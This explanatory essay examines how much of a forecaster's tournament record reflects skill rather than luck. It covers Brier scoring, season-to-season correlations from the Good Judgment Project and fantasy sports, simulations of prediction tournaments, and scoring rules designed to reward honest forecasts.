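# Does forecasting skill persist from season to season, and how many resolved questions would show that an AI forecaster has it?

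## What a forecasting record measures, and what it means for skill to persist

Forecasting skill is the ability to judge the chances of future events more accurately than other people, or than some simple rule, and to keep doing so. Football prediction leagues, online tournaments about elections and wars, and the financial press's league tables of stock analysts all rank people by it. AI forecasters, which are language models joined to software that searches for news and combines answers, now compete too. Each ranking covers one season, meaning one scoring period of any length, and whoever comes top may be the best forecaster or may have been lucky. The next season helps to tell which, because only skill should carry over. Persistence is the degree to which forecasters who did well in one season do well in the next.

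### Scoring a forecast

A probability forecast attaches a number to an event that has a clear definition and a deadline. In November 2011 the Good Judgment Project, a research team that later won a four-year forecasting tournament sponsored by US intelligence, asked its volunteers whether Bashar al-Assad would still be president of Syria at the end of January 2012. He was, so the question resolved "yes". A resolved question is one with a known outcome, and only resolved questions count toward a forecaster's record.

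The usual score for such a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose a volunteer gave Assad a 75% chance of staying in office. If he stayed, the score would be (0.75 − 1)² = 0.0625. If he fell, it would be (0.75 − 0)² = 0.5625. Lower scores are better, with 0 perfect and 1 the worst possible. A forecaster's record is their average score over many questions.

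Published Brier scores use two scales, one from 0 to 1 and the other from 0 to 2. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", which gives twice the 0-to-1 score on any yes/no question. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, follow Brier in their study of the Good Judgment Project's volunteers, so giving 75% to the outcome that happened scores 0.125. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, use the 0-to-1 scale.

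The squaring gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If the event has probability p and the forecaster states q, the score to expect is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term is the uncertainty of the event itself, which no forecaster can remove. The second is the penalty for stating a probability other than p, and it is zero only when q equals p. If the true chance is 70%, stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, and rounding up to 100% gives 0.30.

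Prizes can give forecasters a reason to state probabilities they don't believe. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, MacKay (2025) recalls leading the first World Cup prediction contest in the mathematics department at York with a few matches to go. To protect his lead, he replaced his own estimates with more cautious ones. A player in second or third place has the opposite incentive, to state extreme probabilities in the hope of catching up. When only the winner gets a prize, the rankings therefore partly reflect tactics as well as judgment.

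### Baselines and difficulty

A score of 0.0625 means little without a baseline, a simple forecast that a skilled forecaster has to beat. The crudest baseline is to say 50% on everything, which scores 0.25 whatever happens. Historical frequency is harder to beat. Brier gave an example of ten rain forecasts that scored 0.095 (on the 0-to-1 scale). It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who could not tell one occasion from another and said 30% every time would have scored 0.21. That slightly overstates the baseline's performance, because nobody knows the frequency in advance. Forecasting the long-run climate average of 20% would have scored 0.22.

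The market price is usually the hardest of the three baselines to beat. The colleague who ranked second to MacKay at York had been copying probabilities from the bookmakers' odds all along, so a forecaster can rank near the top of a table without making any judgments of their own. Beating a coin flip proves much less than beating the market. Mellers and colleagues' volunteers averaged 0.30 on the doubled scale, against 0.53 for spreading probability equally over the possible answers, but that gap doesn't show whether any of them were better than the others.

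Raw scores from different sets of questions can't be compared because the baselines differ. MacKay gives the example of forecasting rain in two climates. If it rains on a fraction f of days, always forecasting f gives a Brier score of f(1 − f). That is 0.25 where it rains every other day (MacKay's article prints 0.5, which does not follow from the formula) and 0.09 where it rains one day in ten. A mediocre forecaster in the dry place will have a better score than an excellent one in the wet place.

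Dividing each score by its baseline only partly solves the problem of comparing scores. If two forecasters, one in a wet place and one in a dry place, are each off by ten percentage points every day, each has an expected penalty of 0.01. After the division, that penalty is 4% of the baseline in the wet place and 11% in the dry place. MacKay concludes that "there is no fair way to compare scores in different tournaments".

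The same problem arises within one tournament when people choose their own questions, as the Good Judgment Project's volunteers did, because anyone can improve a raw average by sticking to easy ones. Researchers deal with this by scoring each forecaster against others on the same question. Mellers and colleagues standardized each score by subtracting the average for that question and dividing by the spread. Karvetski and colleagues score a forecast by subtracting its Brier score from that of the median of the preceding 11 forecasts by different people. This also allows for timing, since forecasting is easier the day before the deadline than three months earlier. Item response theory, a more elaborate method from school exam design, estimates each forecaster's ability together with the difficulty of each question and how sharply that question separates good forecasters from poor ones.

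These methods can disagree more than I would expect. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, applied two of them to the same Good Judgment Project data, and the item-response estimates correlated at only 0.30 with the standardized Brier scores. So any ranking depends partly on the choice of adjustment.

A forecasting record also depends, to a lesser extent, on how the tournament scores revised forecasts and skipped questions. Most tournaments let people revise a forecast while the question is open. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) explains that the organisers of the intelligence tournament averaged the daily scores within each question before averaging over questions, so that a question open for a year did not outweigh one open for a week. The Good Judgment Project's leaderboard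 gave a volunteer who skipped a question the average score of comparable volunteers, which pulls scores towards the average. Mellers and colleagues left these filled-in scores out of their analysis for that reason.

Relative scores have their own drawback, because the zero point depends on who else is competing. If the weakest third of a contest drops out, the average of those who remain rises, and a forecaster whose judgment has not changed gets a lower relative score.

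### Skill plus luck

Even on identical questions, with a fair adjustment, the better forecaster does not always get the better score. Suppose an event has a true chance of 10%, and one forecaster says 10% while another says 30%. Nine times in ten the event does not happen, and the first forecaster does better, scoring 0.01 against 0.09. One time in ten it does happen, and the second does better, scoring 0.49 against 0.81. Over a season these chance differences only partly cancel, so some luck remains in the scores.

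The simplest model of a record treats it as a sum. Write a forecaster's adjusted score in two successive seasons, with the sign turned so that higher is better, as

first season = skill + luck₁
second season = skill + luck₂.

The model assumes that skill stays the same, that luck averages zero, and that luck in one season has nothing to do with skill or with luck in the other. The spread of scores across forecasters (their variance) is then the variance of skill plus the variance of luck. Reliability is the share that comes from skill:

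reliability = variance of skill / (variance of skill + variance of luck).

Nobody can observe skill directly, but two seasons of scores are enough to estimate reliability, the share of the variance in scores that comes from skill. A forecaster's two scores have only skill in common, so their covariance equals the variance of skill. Dividing that by the total variance, which is the same in both seasons if the seasons are alike, gives both the reliability and the correlation between the two sets of scores. The correlation therefore estimates skill's share without being squared, as it would be to find how much of one variable another explains. A correlation of 0.65 means that an estimated 65% of the variance comes from skill and 35% from luck.

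The best guess for a forecaster's distance from the average next season is this season's distance multiplied by the same correlation. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* puts the correlation across all the project's forecasters at 0.65. Someone who finished 2 standard deviations above average would then be expected to finish 0.65 × 2 = 1.3 above it next season. The drop of 0.7 is regression to the mean. It can happen without any loss of ability, because a very high score usually includes some good luck, and there is no reason to expect the same luck again.

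The 1.3 is an average. If scores follow a bell curve, individual results scatter around it with a standard deviation of about 0.76, so a forecaster who scored 2 above average has roughly an 18% chance of scoring at least that high again and a 4% chance of finishing below average. Low scores regress too, so after a score 2 below average, the best guess for the next season is 1.3 below. People who change their method after a terrible season will therefore tend to improve even if the new method is no better. The next season still has about as many extreme scores, but many of them belong to different people.

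Reliability depends on the contest as much as on the forecasters. Luck averages out over more questions, so a longer season measures skill more reliably. Atanasov and Himmelstein point out that the same study would find higher correlations with 100 questions than with 30. The effect can be large. Karvetski and colleagues had a language model grade forecasters' written explanations for sixty habits of reasoning and combined the grades into an index of quality. The index correlated at 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts and at 0.51 with forecasters' average accuracy over a season. Once the size of the luck is known, one can calculate how many questions a given reliability requires.

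### Three measures of persistence

The year-to-year correlation across all forecasters is the most informative single number, since it uses everybody and has a direct meaning in the model. Its first weakness is that people drop out. The Good Judgment Project began its first year with 1,593 participants, and Mellers and colleagues analysed the 743 who took part in both years and made at least 30 predictions. The correlation rises if casual players leave, because their scores rested on a handful of questions and were more affected by luck. It falls if the worst forecasters leave, because those who remain differ less in skill.

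Lasting differences in forecasters' scores may also come from their circumstances. The project had randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in teams, with or without training in probability, and where an arrangement continued into the second year, its members stayed in it. Team members scored better (a correlation of 0.30 with accuracy), as did trained volunteers (0.17), so some of the lasting difference between forecasters came from their working conditions. Differences in effort can persist too. Atanasov and Himmelstein found that how often a person revises forecasts is almost perfectly stable from one set of questions to another (0.98), and that frequent revisers score better. Steady effort is as useful as talent to someone choosing whom to listen to, but it is less dependable because people can stop making it.

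Real change in skill has the opposite effect, lowering the year-to-year correlation below the reliability of a single season. One way to detect it is to compare the year-to-year correlation with the correlation between two random halves of each forecaster's questions, since each half mixes early and late questions. Atanasov and Himmelstein found a split-half correlation of 0.74 for 515 of the project's forecasters. They also list correlations of 0.37 and 0.44 between end-of-season leaderboard ranks in successive seasons. But the leaderboard used filled-in scores for skipped questions and the split-half figure used standardized scores, so the two sets of correlations differ in more than timing, and I don't think comparing them can settle how much skill changed.

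The share of a top group that stays on top is easier to explain than a correlation but harder to interpret. AI Impacts reports that roughly 70% of superforecasters, the project's name for the top 2% in a season, kept their status the following year. But under the skill-plus-luck model with bell-shaped scores, the correlation of 0.65 implies that only about 27% of the top 2% would finish there again. Either keeping the status took less than a second finish in the top 2% of the whole field, or something had improved these people's scores in the meantime. A retention rate also depends heavily on the cutoff. A forecaster who slips from the top 1% to the top 3% counts as a failure, although their rank has barely changed. The rate has to be compared with chance, which is 2% for a top 2% and 50% for a top half.

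The third measure is the edge that a selected group keeps on new questions. Mellers and colleagues waited until 25 questions had closed, picked out the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters, and followed both groups through the 199th question. The groups stayed 0.54 standard deviations apart on average, although the volunteers had attempted only about 15 questions each when the researchers sorted them. The design is strong because the later questions played no part in the selection, so the gap already reflects regression to the mean. But a gap between the best and the worst can come largely from careless people at the bottom, and in that case it is little evidence that the leaders are better than ordinary competent forecasters. Comparing the selected group with the middle of the field, or with a baseline, avoids this problem.

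Being selected can also change how well people forecast. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers 2015) reports that superforecasters stayed accurate over hundreds of questions, two years in a row, instead of regressing to the mean as expected. If scores in the two years have a correlation of 0.65, a top 2% that averages about 2.4 standard deviations above the field in the first year should fall to about 1.6 in the second. If a group doesn't fall, either its scores are far more reliable than the rest of the field's or its members improved enough to offset the lost luck. Real improvement is quite plausible here, because the project had put its superforecasters into elite teams. The result is good evidence that selecting people and then organising them well produces accurate forecasts, but weaker evidence about how well their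 first-year scores alone would have predicted their second-year scores.

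## How much of one season is luck: theory and simulation

The skill-plus-luck model leaves the size of the luck open, but for the Brier score some algebra supplies it. Take one question with true chance p, stated probability q and outcome X (1 or 0). MacKay splits the score into three parts. With lower scores better, they are

(X − q)² = p(1 − p) + (1 − 2q)(X − p) + (q − p)².

The first and last parts, the event's own uncertainty and the penalty for error, also appear in the formula for the expected score. The middle part is luck, which averages zero over many questions but moves the score up or down on any single question, depending on what happened. Luck does not affect the score of a 50% forecast, because 1 − 2q is then zero. The further a forecast lies from 50%, the more its score depends on the outcome.

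Suppose every event in a tournament has an even chance, and one forecaster misjudges each by 10 points, saying 60% or 40%. They score 0.16 when the event goes the way they leaned and 0.36 when it doesn't, while a perfect forecaster scores 0.25 every time. The misjudgment adds an average penalty of 0.01 a question, while luck moves the score by 0.1 in either direction, ten times as much. Averaging over more questions divides the typical luck by the square root of their number and leaves the penalty unchanged. After 100 questions, the typical luck is 0.01, the same size as the penalty, and the worse forecaster still beats the perfect one 16% of the time, since they need only 56 events to go the way they leaned. After 400 questions, they win 2% of the time.

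Smaller errors are far harder to detect, because the penalty shrinks with the square of the error, while the effect of luck shrinks only in proportion to it. On even-odds events, a forecaster who is off by 5 percentage points beats the perfect one about 31% of the time over 100 questions, and reducing that to 2% takes 1,600 questions. Even odds are the worst case. If the events all have a 90% chance and the forecaster says 80%, the perfect forecaster loses only about 5% of the time over 100 questions. Both forecasters lose points when a 90% event fails to happen, and luck that affects both equally does not change who wins.

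### The York tournaments

Nobody in a real contest knows the true chances, so MacKay looks at the gap between two players' average scores. Luck gives that gap a standard deviation of at most δ/√N, where δ is the typical difference between their forecasts and N is the number of questions. For forecasts about 10 percentage points apart over 100 questions, this limit is 0.01. MacKay's rule of thumb is therefore that a winner whose margin exceeds 0.02, or two standard deviations, is almost certainly the best forecaster.

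The World Cup contests at York fell far short of that. Players gave probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss in each of 64 matches. Giving each result a probability of one third would have scored 0.333, and using the historical frequencies would have scored 0.327. MacKay won in 2010 with 0.298, ahead of the runner-up by 0.002. In both of the York tournaments that used the Brier score, less than 0.01 separated first place from third, and MacKay concludes that each winner "had probably got lucky". The contest could rank the top 15 to 20 players only to within three to five positions either way.

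Even if MacKay's forecasts had differed from the runner-up's by only 3 points a match, luck could have moved the gap between their scores by up to about 0.004, twice the actual margin. The 0.02 figure may be too strict for these two players because their forecasts were similar. The runner-up was copying the bookmakers' odds, and MacKay's late forecasts almost matched those odds.

*Wisdom of the crowds forecasting the 2018 FIFA Men's World Cup* (2020) found a similar result by simulating a different contest. It took 57 users' forecasts for 64 matches, treated one user's probabilities as the truth, and repeatedly drew new results from them. The simulation showed that telling two very good forecasters apart would take hundreds of matches. The paper adds that only forecasting models could realistically supply that many forecasts, because people would find it too burdensome.

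### Why the best forecaster rarely wins

Beating one rival is much easier than beating a whole field. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) simulated tournaments of 100 questions, ten at each true probability of 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. Each contestant has an error of fixed size. A contestant with a 10-point error, for example, states a probability 10 points above or below the true one, and a coin flip decides the direction on each question.

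In the model's two-person contests, a contestant with a 10-point error beats one with a 15-point error 78% of the time, and one with a 20-point error 92% of the time. When Aldous entered 300 contestants, with errors spread evenly from 0 to 30 points, the most frequent winners ranked around 100th in accuracy, and the few most accurate never won.

Den Rooijen (2026), in *Competing in a Prediction Tournament*, a bachelor's thesis, reran this model 100,000 times and counted wins for individual contestants:

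| Contestant's error | Wins in 100,000 tournaments |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 0 |
| 5 points | 318 |
| 10 points | 896 |
| 15 points | 524 |
| 20 points | 205 |
| 30 points | 24 |

If winners had been chosen at random, each contestant would have won about 333 times. The contestant with a 5-point error won slightly less often than that, and the perfect forecaster won less often than a contestant with a 30-point error.

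This happens because near-perfect contestants make nearly the same forecasts and get nearly the same score, as if there were only one of them. Contestants with 10-point errors scatter around the true probabilities, and some happen to err toward what actually occurs. Aldous gives a simple case in which every event has an even chance. Over 100 questions, a perfect forecaster's total score is exactly 25. A contestant with a 10-point error has an expected total of 26, with a standard deviation of 0.98, and so has about a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster. With thirty such contestants, the chance that none of them does is below 1%. In a field of 300, Aldous expects a winning total of around 23, which is better than a perfect forecaster's 25.

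Scores can persist strongly from season to season even if a tournament is nearly useless for ordering the best forecasters. In Aldous's model, differences in accuracy give contestants' average scores a standard deviation of about 0.022, and luck contributes a standard deviation of about 0.014. Scores from two such seasons would therefore correlate at roughly 0.7, close to the 0.65 reported for the Good Judgment Project. Most of the spread comes from the poor forecasters, because penalties grow with the square of the error, so a tournament can separate good forecasters from bad ones quite well.

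The extreme version of the paradox depends on some contestants being almost perfect. When Aldous raised the range of errors to 5–35 points, then to 10–40 and 15–45, the more accurate contestants soon won more often, though still less often than one might expect. The top ten finishers in the 15–45 version were also a mix of more and less accurate contestants. These versions look more realistic to me than the original, because few people who forecast elections and wars can be within a few points of the true chance every time.

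The exact shape of the errors matters less, since the effect was stronger when their size varied continuously than when it was fixed. A more serious weakness, as Aldous acknowledges, is that the contestants err independently. Real forecasters read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction, so a field of 300 has far fewer than 300 independent chances of a lucky streak. When Aldous considers contestants who all overestimate the probabilities, the most accurate one has a comparatively good chance of winning, because the others do well only if unusually many events happen.

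It is hard to know which version describes a given tournament. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) notes that, under a certain model, one can roughly estimate the top scorers' accuracy from the distribution of scores, but that the model's assumptions "are not readily verifiable". Aldous's results still cast some doubt on the Good Judgment Project's practice of promoting each year's top scorers, which assumes that a high finish is strong evidence of ability. They cast less doubt on its training methods, which researchers can test by random assignment.

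### Prizes for first place

So far the contestants have reported their true beliefs, but a prize for first place rewards tactical forecasts, and the gain can be large. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which one forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance and another believes 90%. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks is 20% likely. If she reports 95% instead, her expected score is worse, but she wins whenever the event happens, which she thinks is 80% likely.

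This gets worse with more forecasters. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an event with an even chance of happening, on which Alice says 50%, Bob 90% and Charlie 10%. Alice is by far the best forecaster but cannot win, because either Bob or Charlie is always closer to the outcome.

People act on these incentives. Andrew Landgraf won the 2017 basketball contest on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, by modelling both the games and the other entries, then searching for the submission most likely to finish in the top five. After 2014, York switched to a logarithmic score, which gives minus infinity to a player who puts 0% on something that happens. Some players still made all-or-nothing forecasts near the end and finished on minus infinity. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment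 Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, found the same incentive in tournaments on Metaculus, a forecasting platform, where the prizes went to the top few places. They add that such prizes discourage people from sharing information.

In Den Rooijen's simulations, a forecaster can win more often by exaggerating. One rule pushes every forecast towards 0 or 100%, turning 25% into about 14% and 75% into about 86%. If only the perfect forecaster uses it, their wins rise from 0 to 1,874 in 100,000 tournaments. A contestant with a 10-point error gains less, rising from 896 wins to 1,493 with a milder version, and those with errors of 20 points or more gain little or nothing. Exaggerating helps by setting a forecaster apart from the field, so if all 299 opponents exaggerate, the perfect forecaster does best by being honest, with 2,891 wins compared with 0 if they exaggerate too.

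*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) proves that honest forecasts need not give the best chance of winning, even in a long season. In its example, one forecaster knows the true chances, which are all 10% or 90%, and everyone else says about 50%. With 32 or more questions, the expert is more likely to win by saying 70% when the true chance is 90% than by staying close to the truth. Moderate forecasts lower the expert's expected score somewhat but reduce the role of luck, and a leader who is far ahead mainly needs to avoid bad luck. MacKay's caution at the end of the 2010 contest followed the same logic.

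Monroe and colleagues also prove that two rivals will stay roughly honest if they are close in skill and unsure enough about each other's forecasts. The researchers expect the temptation to exaggerate to return when there are more than two good forecasters, since each must beat the best of the others.

### Better rules for choosing a winner

Witkowski and colleagues prove that a rule must include some randomness to make honesty strictly the best policy in every situation. If everyone else's forecasts are fixed, a rule without randomness has only finitely many possible results. A forecaster can choose among infinitely many probabilities, so some dishonest forecasts must do as well as honest ones.

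Their solution is a lottery on every question, called ELF. With n forecasters, each has a chance of winning the question's point equal to

1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others),

where a score is 1 minus the Brier score. Whoever collects the most points wins the tournament. A forecaster can raise their chance of each point only by improving their own expected score, so honesty is best, provided the events are independent. The drawback is that even a perfect forecaster among hopeless ones has a chance of at most 2/n on each question. The lottery therefore adds a great deal of luck of its own.

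The number of questions such a rule needs to find a good forecaster depends on ε, the amount by which the winner's average penalty may exceed the best forecaster's, and on δ, the acceptable chance of failure. In the 2018 version of the paper, Witkowski and colleagues proved a bound on this number for ELF that grows with the square of the number of forecasters. Frongillo and colleagues improved the bound so that it grows roughly in proportion to the number of forecasters, and showed that ELF cannot do fundamentally better.

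They also proposed an alternative, Multiplicative Weights, which draws the winner at random with odds that rise exponentially with total score. Small changes in a forecast then barely affect the odds, so forecasters never gain from large exaggerations. The table gives a sufficient number of questions for each case, with an example for 300 forecasters, ε = 0.01 (the score penalty for a 10-point error) and δ = 5%.

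| Rule | Honesty | Questions that suffice | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score wins | Assumed, but the rule rewards exaggeration | 2 ln(n/δ)/ε² | 174,000 |
| ELF | Best policy | 5(n − 1) ln(4(n − 1)/δ)/ε² | 151 million |
| Multiplicative Weights | Best policy to within 0.1 points | 200 ln(2n/δ)/ε² | 19 million |

No contest will ever ask that many questions, but these are worst-case guarantees, and the real requirement can be much smaller. In MacKay's even-odds example, a perfect forecaster needs about 270 questions for a 95% chance of beating one rival with a 10-point error. Against 299 such rivals with independent errors, about 1,300 questions are enough, and against ten times as many rivals, about 1,700. This slow growth matches the logarithm in the formulas, and Frongillo and colleagues prove that no rule can avoid it. A field of hundreds is therefore manageable in a season with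 thousands of questions, but it is a serious problem in a typical tournament, which has only 50 or 100.

Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOMAC*, know of no meaningful competition that has used either of the randomised rules. Their proposal has no lottery and aims to directly reduce the effect of lucky outcomes on scores. It scores each forecaster against the average forecast of the most accurate other contestants, roughly the top 5%, instead of against what happened. If an event with a true chance of 5% happens, someone who said 6% scores badly under the usual rule. Under WOMAC, that forecast might be compared with 4%, and the same person would score well.

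WOMAC was tested on 50 questions from a 2023 contest run by the blog Astral Codex Ten, with 1,683 forecasters, and on 58 questions from a US intelligence research programme, with 304 forecasters. Each test scored everyone by both methods on 5 to 40 randomly drawn questions, then compared how well the scores predicted ordinary Brier scores on 10 other questions. WOMAC scores were better predictors on both datasets, so they give more information about skill from a short season.

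WOMAC's effect on incentives is less certain. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is a stable strategy when the scoring uses the true probabilities, but not when it uses WOMAC's estimate of them. WOMAC also takes points from forecasters who disagree with the best of the crowd because they see something it has missed, and these are the forecasters that tournament organizers might most want to find.

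## Sports prediction competitions

In simulated tournaments, scores across a whole field can persist even when the winner was mostly lucky. Sports contests can test this with real people, because many entrants return every year and each season has hundreds of games. Published correlations for one fantasy football game cover thirteen seasons and millions of entrants, but analyses of several other contests cover only one season. Those analyses show how widely scores spread but not which entrants would have done well again.

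### Picking players

In Fantasy Premier League, an online game based on English football, each entrant, called a manager, spends an imaginary £100 million on a squad of 15 footballers. The squad earns points for how those footballers perform in real matches over 38 rounds, and the manager can change one player between rounds without losing points. O'Brien, Gleeson and O'Sullivan (2020), in *Identification of skill in an online game*, collected managers' points totals for the 13 seasons from 2006–07 to 2018–19. About 2.6 million managers had totals for both of the last two seasons, and the correlation between their two totals was 0.42. Across all twelve pairs of successive seasons, the correlation averaged 0.43 and ranged from 0.37 to 0.47.

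If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.43 means that roughly one in ten of the top 1% would finish there again, about ten times the rate expected by chance.

The correlation also falls as seasons get further apart. It averages 0.37 for seasons two years apart, 0.32 for three years and 0.24 for six, and it is 0.14 between the first season and the last. In the simple skill-plus-luck model, where skill never changes, all of these figures would be the same. So something about the managers changes, whether ability, free time or interest. The correlation falls by about 15% a year over the first few years. Extending that trend back to a gap of zero years gives about 0.5, a rough estimate of the reliability of a single season. Changes in the managers would then explain the drop from 0.5 to 0.43 for consecutive seasons.

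These figures depend on who is in the data. O'Brien and colleagues started from people who entered in 2019–20 and looked up their past results, so anyone who had given up by then is missing. If the people who gave up were mostly weak managers, the correlation is lower than it would be with them included. Teams abandoned mid-season raise the correlation, because a person who loses interest every November will score badly every year for reasons that have little to do with judgment. About 15% of the top 900,000 managers in 2018–19 ended the season with a one-off bonus unused. O'Brien and colleagues think this probably reflects lost interest, and they expect the share to be higher further down the table.

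More experienced managers also score higher. In 2018–19, when the winner scored 2,659 points, managers scored about 22 points more for each earlier season they had played. Practice may explain this, but better managers may also be more likely to keep playing.

Daily fantasy games settle in a day or so, and people can play hundreds of them in a season. *Luck and the Law* (Getty, Li and colleagues, 2018) analysed two seasons of contests on FanDuel, a site where players pay to enter line-ups of athletes in baseball, basketball, American football or ice hockey. Either two players compete head to head or the top half of a pool wins, so the baseline win rate is 50%. The number of players in the pool contests ranged from about 31,000 in hockey to 312,000 in American football.

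Getty and colleagues compared each player's win rate in the first half of a season with the same player's rate in the second half. People tend to quit after a run of losses, so the researchers first removed everyone's last five games. Their measure of skill is

R* = 1 − B/A,

where A is the variance of players' combined results over the two halves and B is the variance of the difference between the halves. If only luck matters, A and B are equal and R* is 0. If only skill matters, the halves agree, B is 0 and R* is 1. With equal numbers of games and an average win rate of 50%, this works out to 2r/(1 + r), where r is the correlation between the halves. That is the standard formula for the reliability of a full season, so an R* of 0.5 means that about half of the variance in win rates comes from skill.

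R* reached 0.5 among players with at least about 5 games of fantasy basketball, 20 of baseball, 25 of American football and 40 of hockey. The sports fell in a similar order when real players' line-ups were compared with random ones that used most of the same budget. The real players' line-ups won 95% of the time in basketball and 68% in hockey.

This is persistence within a season, and the Fantasy Premier League figures suggest it would be lower from one year to the next. The most active players won 61% of the time and the least active 48%. However, the most active group had only 2 to 15 people per sport and season, and people who win have a reason to play more. FanDuel supplied the data and some of the funding but had no editorial control. It had an interest in the answer because the legality of cash contests in the United States usually depends on whether skill or chance dominates.

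### Forecasting results

Squiggle is a website where the owners of computer models for Australian rules football post a predicted margin for every men's AFL game. It accepts only models that have a reasonable record and don't use bookmakers' prices or other human judgments. In 2024 it ranked 27 forecasters over 216 games by mean absolute error, the average number of points by which their predicted margins missed.

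Since 2018 Squiggle has also published "s10", a weighted average of the previous season's ten best models. The model run by Matter of Stats, a sports statistics blog, was included every year from 2018 to 2024, so it had finished in the top ten seven seasons running. It then came 22nd in 2024. The small field in some seasons weakens this streak as evidence of persistence. In 2018 there were only 11 entrants, so all but one made the top ten.

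Matter of Stats' *Eight Years of Squiggle Performance* examines how much of the fall to 22nd was bad luck. It keeps every model's 2024 forecasts fixed and replays the season 10,000 times with simulated results. For each game, the simulation takes the bookmakers' expected margin and adds a random error with a standard deviation of 8 points, to allow for the bookmakers being slightly wrong. It then draws a result around that adjusted margin with a standard deviation of 32 points.

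Almost every forecaster finished in a wide range of places across the replays. The blog's own model missed by 27.34 points a game in the real season, 0.65 more than its average in the replays. The gap between 10th and 22nd place was only about 0.4 points a game. A gap that small means little, because if two models' predicted margins typically differ by 6 points, luck alone gives the gap between their average errors a standard deviation of about 6/√216, or 0.4 points.

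A lot of the luck is common to all the models. In 2017 every forecaster did much worse than the replays predicted, and in 2022 every one did better. Matter of Stats estimates that well over 100 forecaster-seasons amount to only 15 or 20 independent ones. An unusually high or low error in one year may therefore be due more to that year's football than to the model.

The simulation treats the bookmakers' margins as the true ones, so if a model really is better than the bookmakers, the replays will count its advantage as luck. The figure of 8 points isn't an independent check, since the blogger chose it to match the spread of scores in 2024. In Matter of Stats' *Squiggle Performances Revisited*, the blogger replaced the bookmakers' margins with those of s10 and got very similar results. But in 2024 s10 still included the blog's own model, so its margins were partly built from the forecasts being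 tested.

The results of another model, AFLLab, give a reason to doubt the bookmaker version. AFLLab was the luckiest forecaster in the 2019 replays and finished well above its expected place in 2024, and its place was also among the worst fits in 2021 and 2023. Luck alone should not make the same model stand out so often, so the assumed margins may be missing something about it. Matter of Stats does not report a year-to-year correlation for the contest, and the replays can't substitute for one because they show how much ranks could move if skill stayed fixed, not how much skill there is.

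Human players find exact scores hard to forecast. *Going with your Gut* (Singleton, Reade and Brown, 2019) studied 150 players of a Premier League game on the website Superbru, chosen at random from those who forecast all 380 matches of 2017–18. The players got the exact score right 9.2% of the time and the result (win, loss or draw) right 49.6%. Always forecasting a home win would have got the result right 45.3% of the time.

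The 150 players' success rates on results had a standard deviation of 2.65 percentage points, compared with the 2.56 expected if all had been equally good and had independent luck on every match. The best player's 55% is no higher than the luckiest of 150 equally good players would normally reach. The clearest sign of a real difference in skill is the worst player's 35.5%, which is far too low to blame on luck. Assuming independent luck understates the role of skill, because players often pick the same winner, and the luck they share doesn't separate them. One season of data is not enough to tell whether the best player would have led again.

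Singleton and colleagues found that when Superbru players revised a score forecast, the new one was right 7.7% of the time, while the first would have been right 9.2% of the time. Players' revised forecasts were also less accurate than their own unrevised ones. In the Good Judgment Project, by contrast, frequent revisers were more accurate. The difference may be that people following a political question for months can learn something new. Half of the Superbru revisions came within about a minute of the first forecast, so these players were probably second-guessing themselves.

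Predict, a basketball contest run by the analysis site Cleaning the Glass, asked for probabilities on questions such as whether the Golden State Warriors would win the championship, and scored each person against the crowd average. Cleaning the Glass' *Learning from Predict* reports that 73 of the 1,260 people who answered at least 15 questions in the first season beat the crowd. The site's author answered 31 questions and lost to the crowd but beat 92% of entrants, then finished at the 37th percentile in a separate contest on that season's playoffs. One person's two results can't measure persistence, but they show how far a rank can fall within months. Season-long questions counted heavily in the scoring, and several of the top ten finishers said luck on one or two of them had mattered.

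### Betting against the spread

Entrants in American football contests usually pick which team will beat the point spread, the bookmakers' forecast of the margin. If a team is a 7-point favourite, a pick on that team wins only if it wins by more than 7. A good spread makes each side about equally likely to beat it, so the baseline is 50%. Someone betting money risks $11 to win $10 and must win 52.4% of bets to break even.

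The best-known contest is the SuperContest in Las Vegas, where entrants pay $1,500 and choose five games a week for 17 weeks, 85 picks in all. From 2013 to 2018, entrants who made picks in all 17 weeks did no better as a group than a coin flip. About a fifth of entrants don't finish, and they are probably weaker on average, so the full field is unlikely to have done better. The better contestants were less prone to recency bias, the tendency to overweight a team's latest results. This may be a real skill, but in any run of seasons some habits will succeed by chance, and the people who have them will look skilled until the habits stop working.

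KenPom, a basketball statistics site, tested persistence in a season with 515 entrants. Each week from the fifth to the ninth, it compared how the top 25 and bottom 25 entrants did on their next picks. The top group won 53.3% and the bottom group 52.1%. The standard error of that gap is about 2.6 percentage points, so the test found no sign of skill, but it would also have missed a real gap of 3 or 4 points. The best records also looked like luck. After 45 picks, two entrants had won at least 32. If all 515 had flipped coins, about two would have done so (KenPom's own estimate is three).

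Larger fields produce better winning records by chance alone. ESPN describes a champion who beat 1,853 others by getting 65% of picks right, and notes that later winners, in larger fields, increasingly finished above 70%. If 1,854 people picked by tossing coins, the best of them would typically get about 68% of 85 picks right. A season's winner can therefore have a record that would make a professional bettor rich without that record being evidence of skill.

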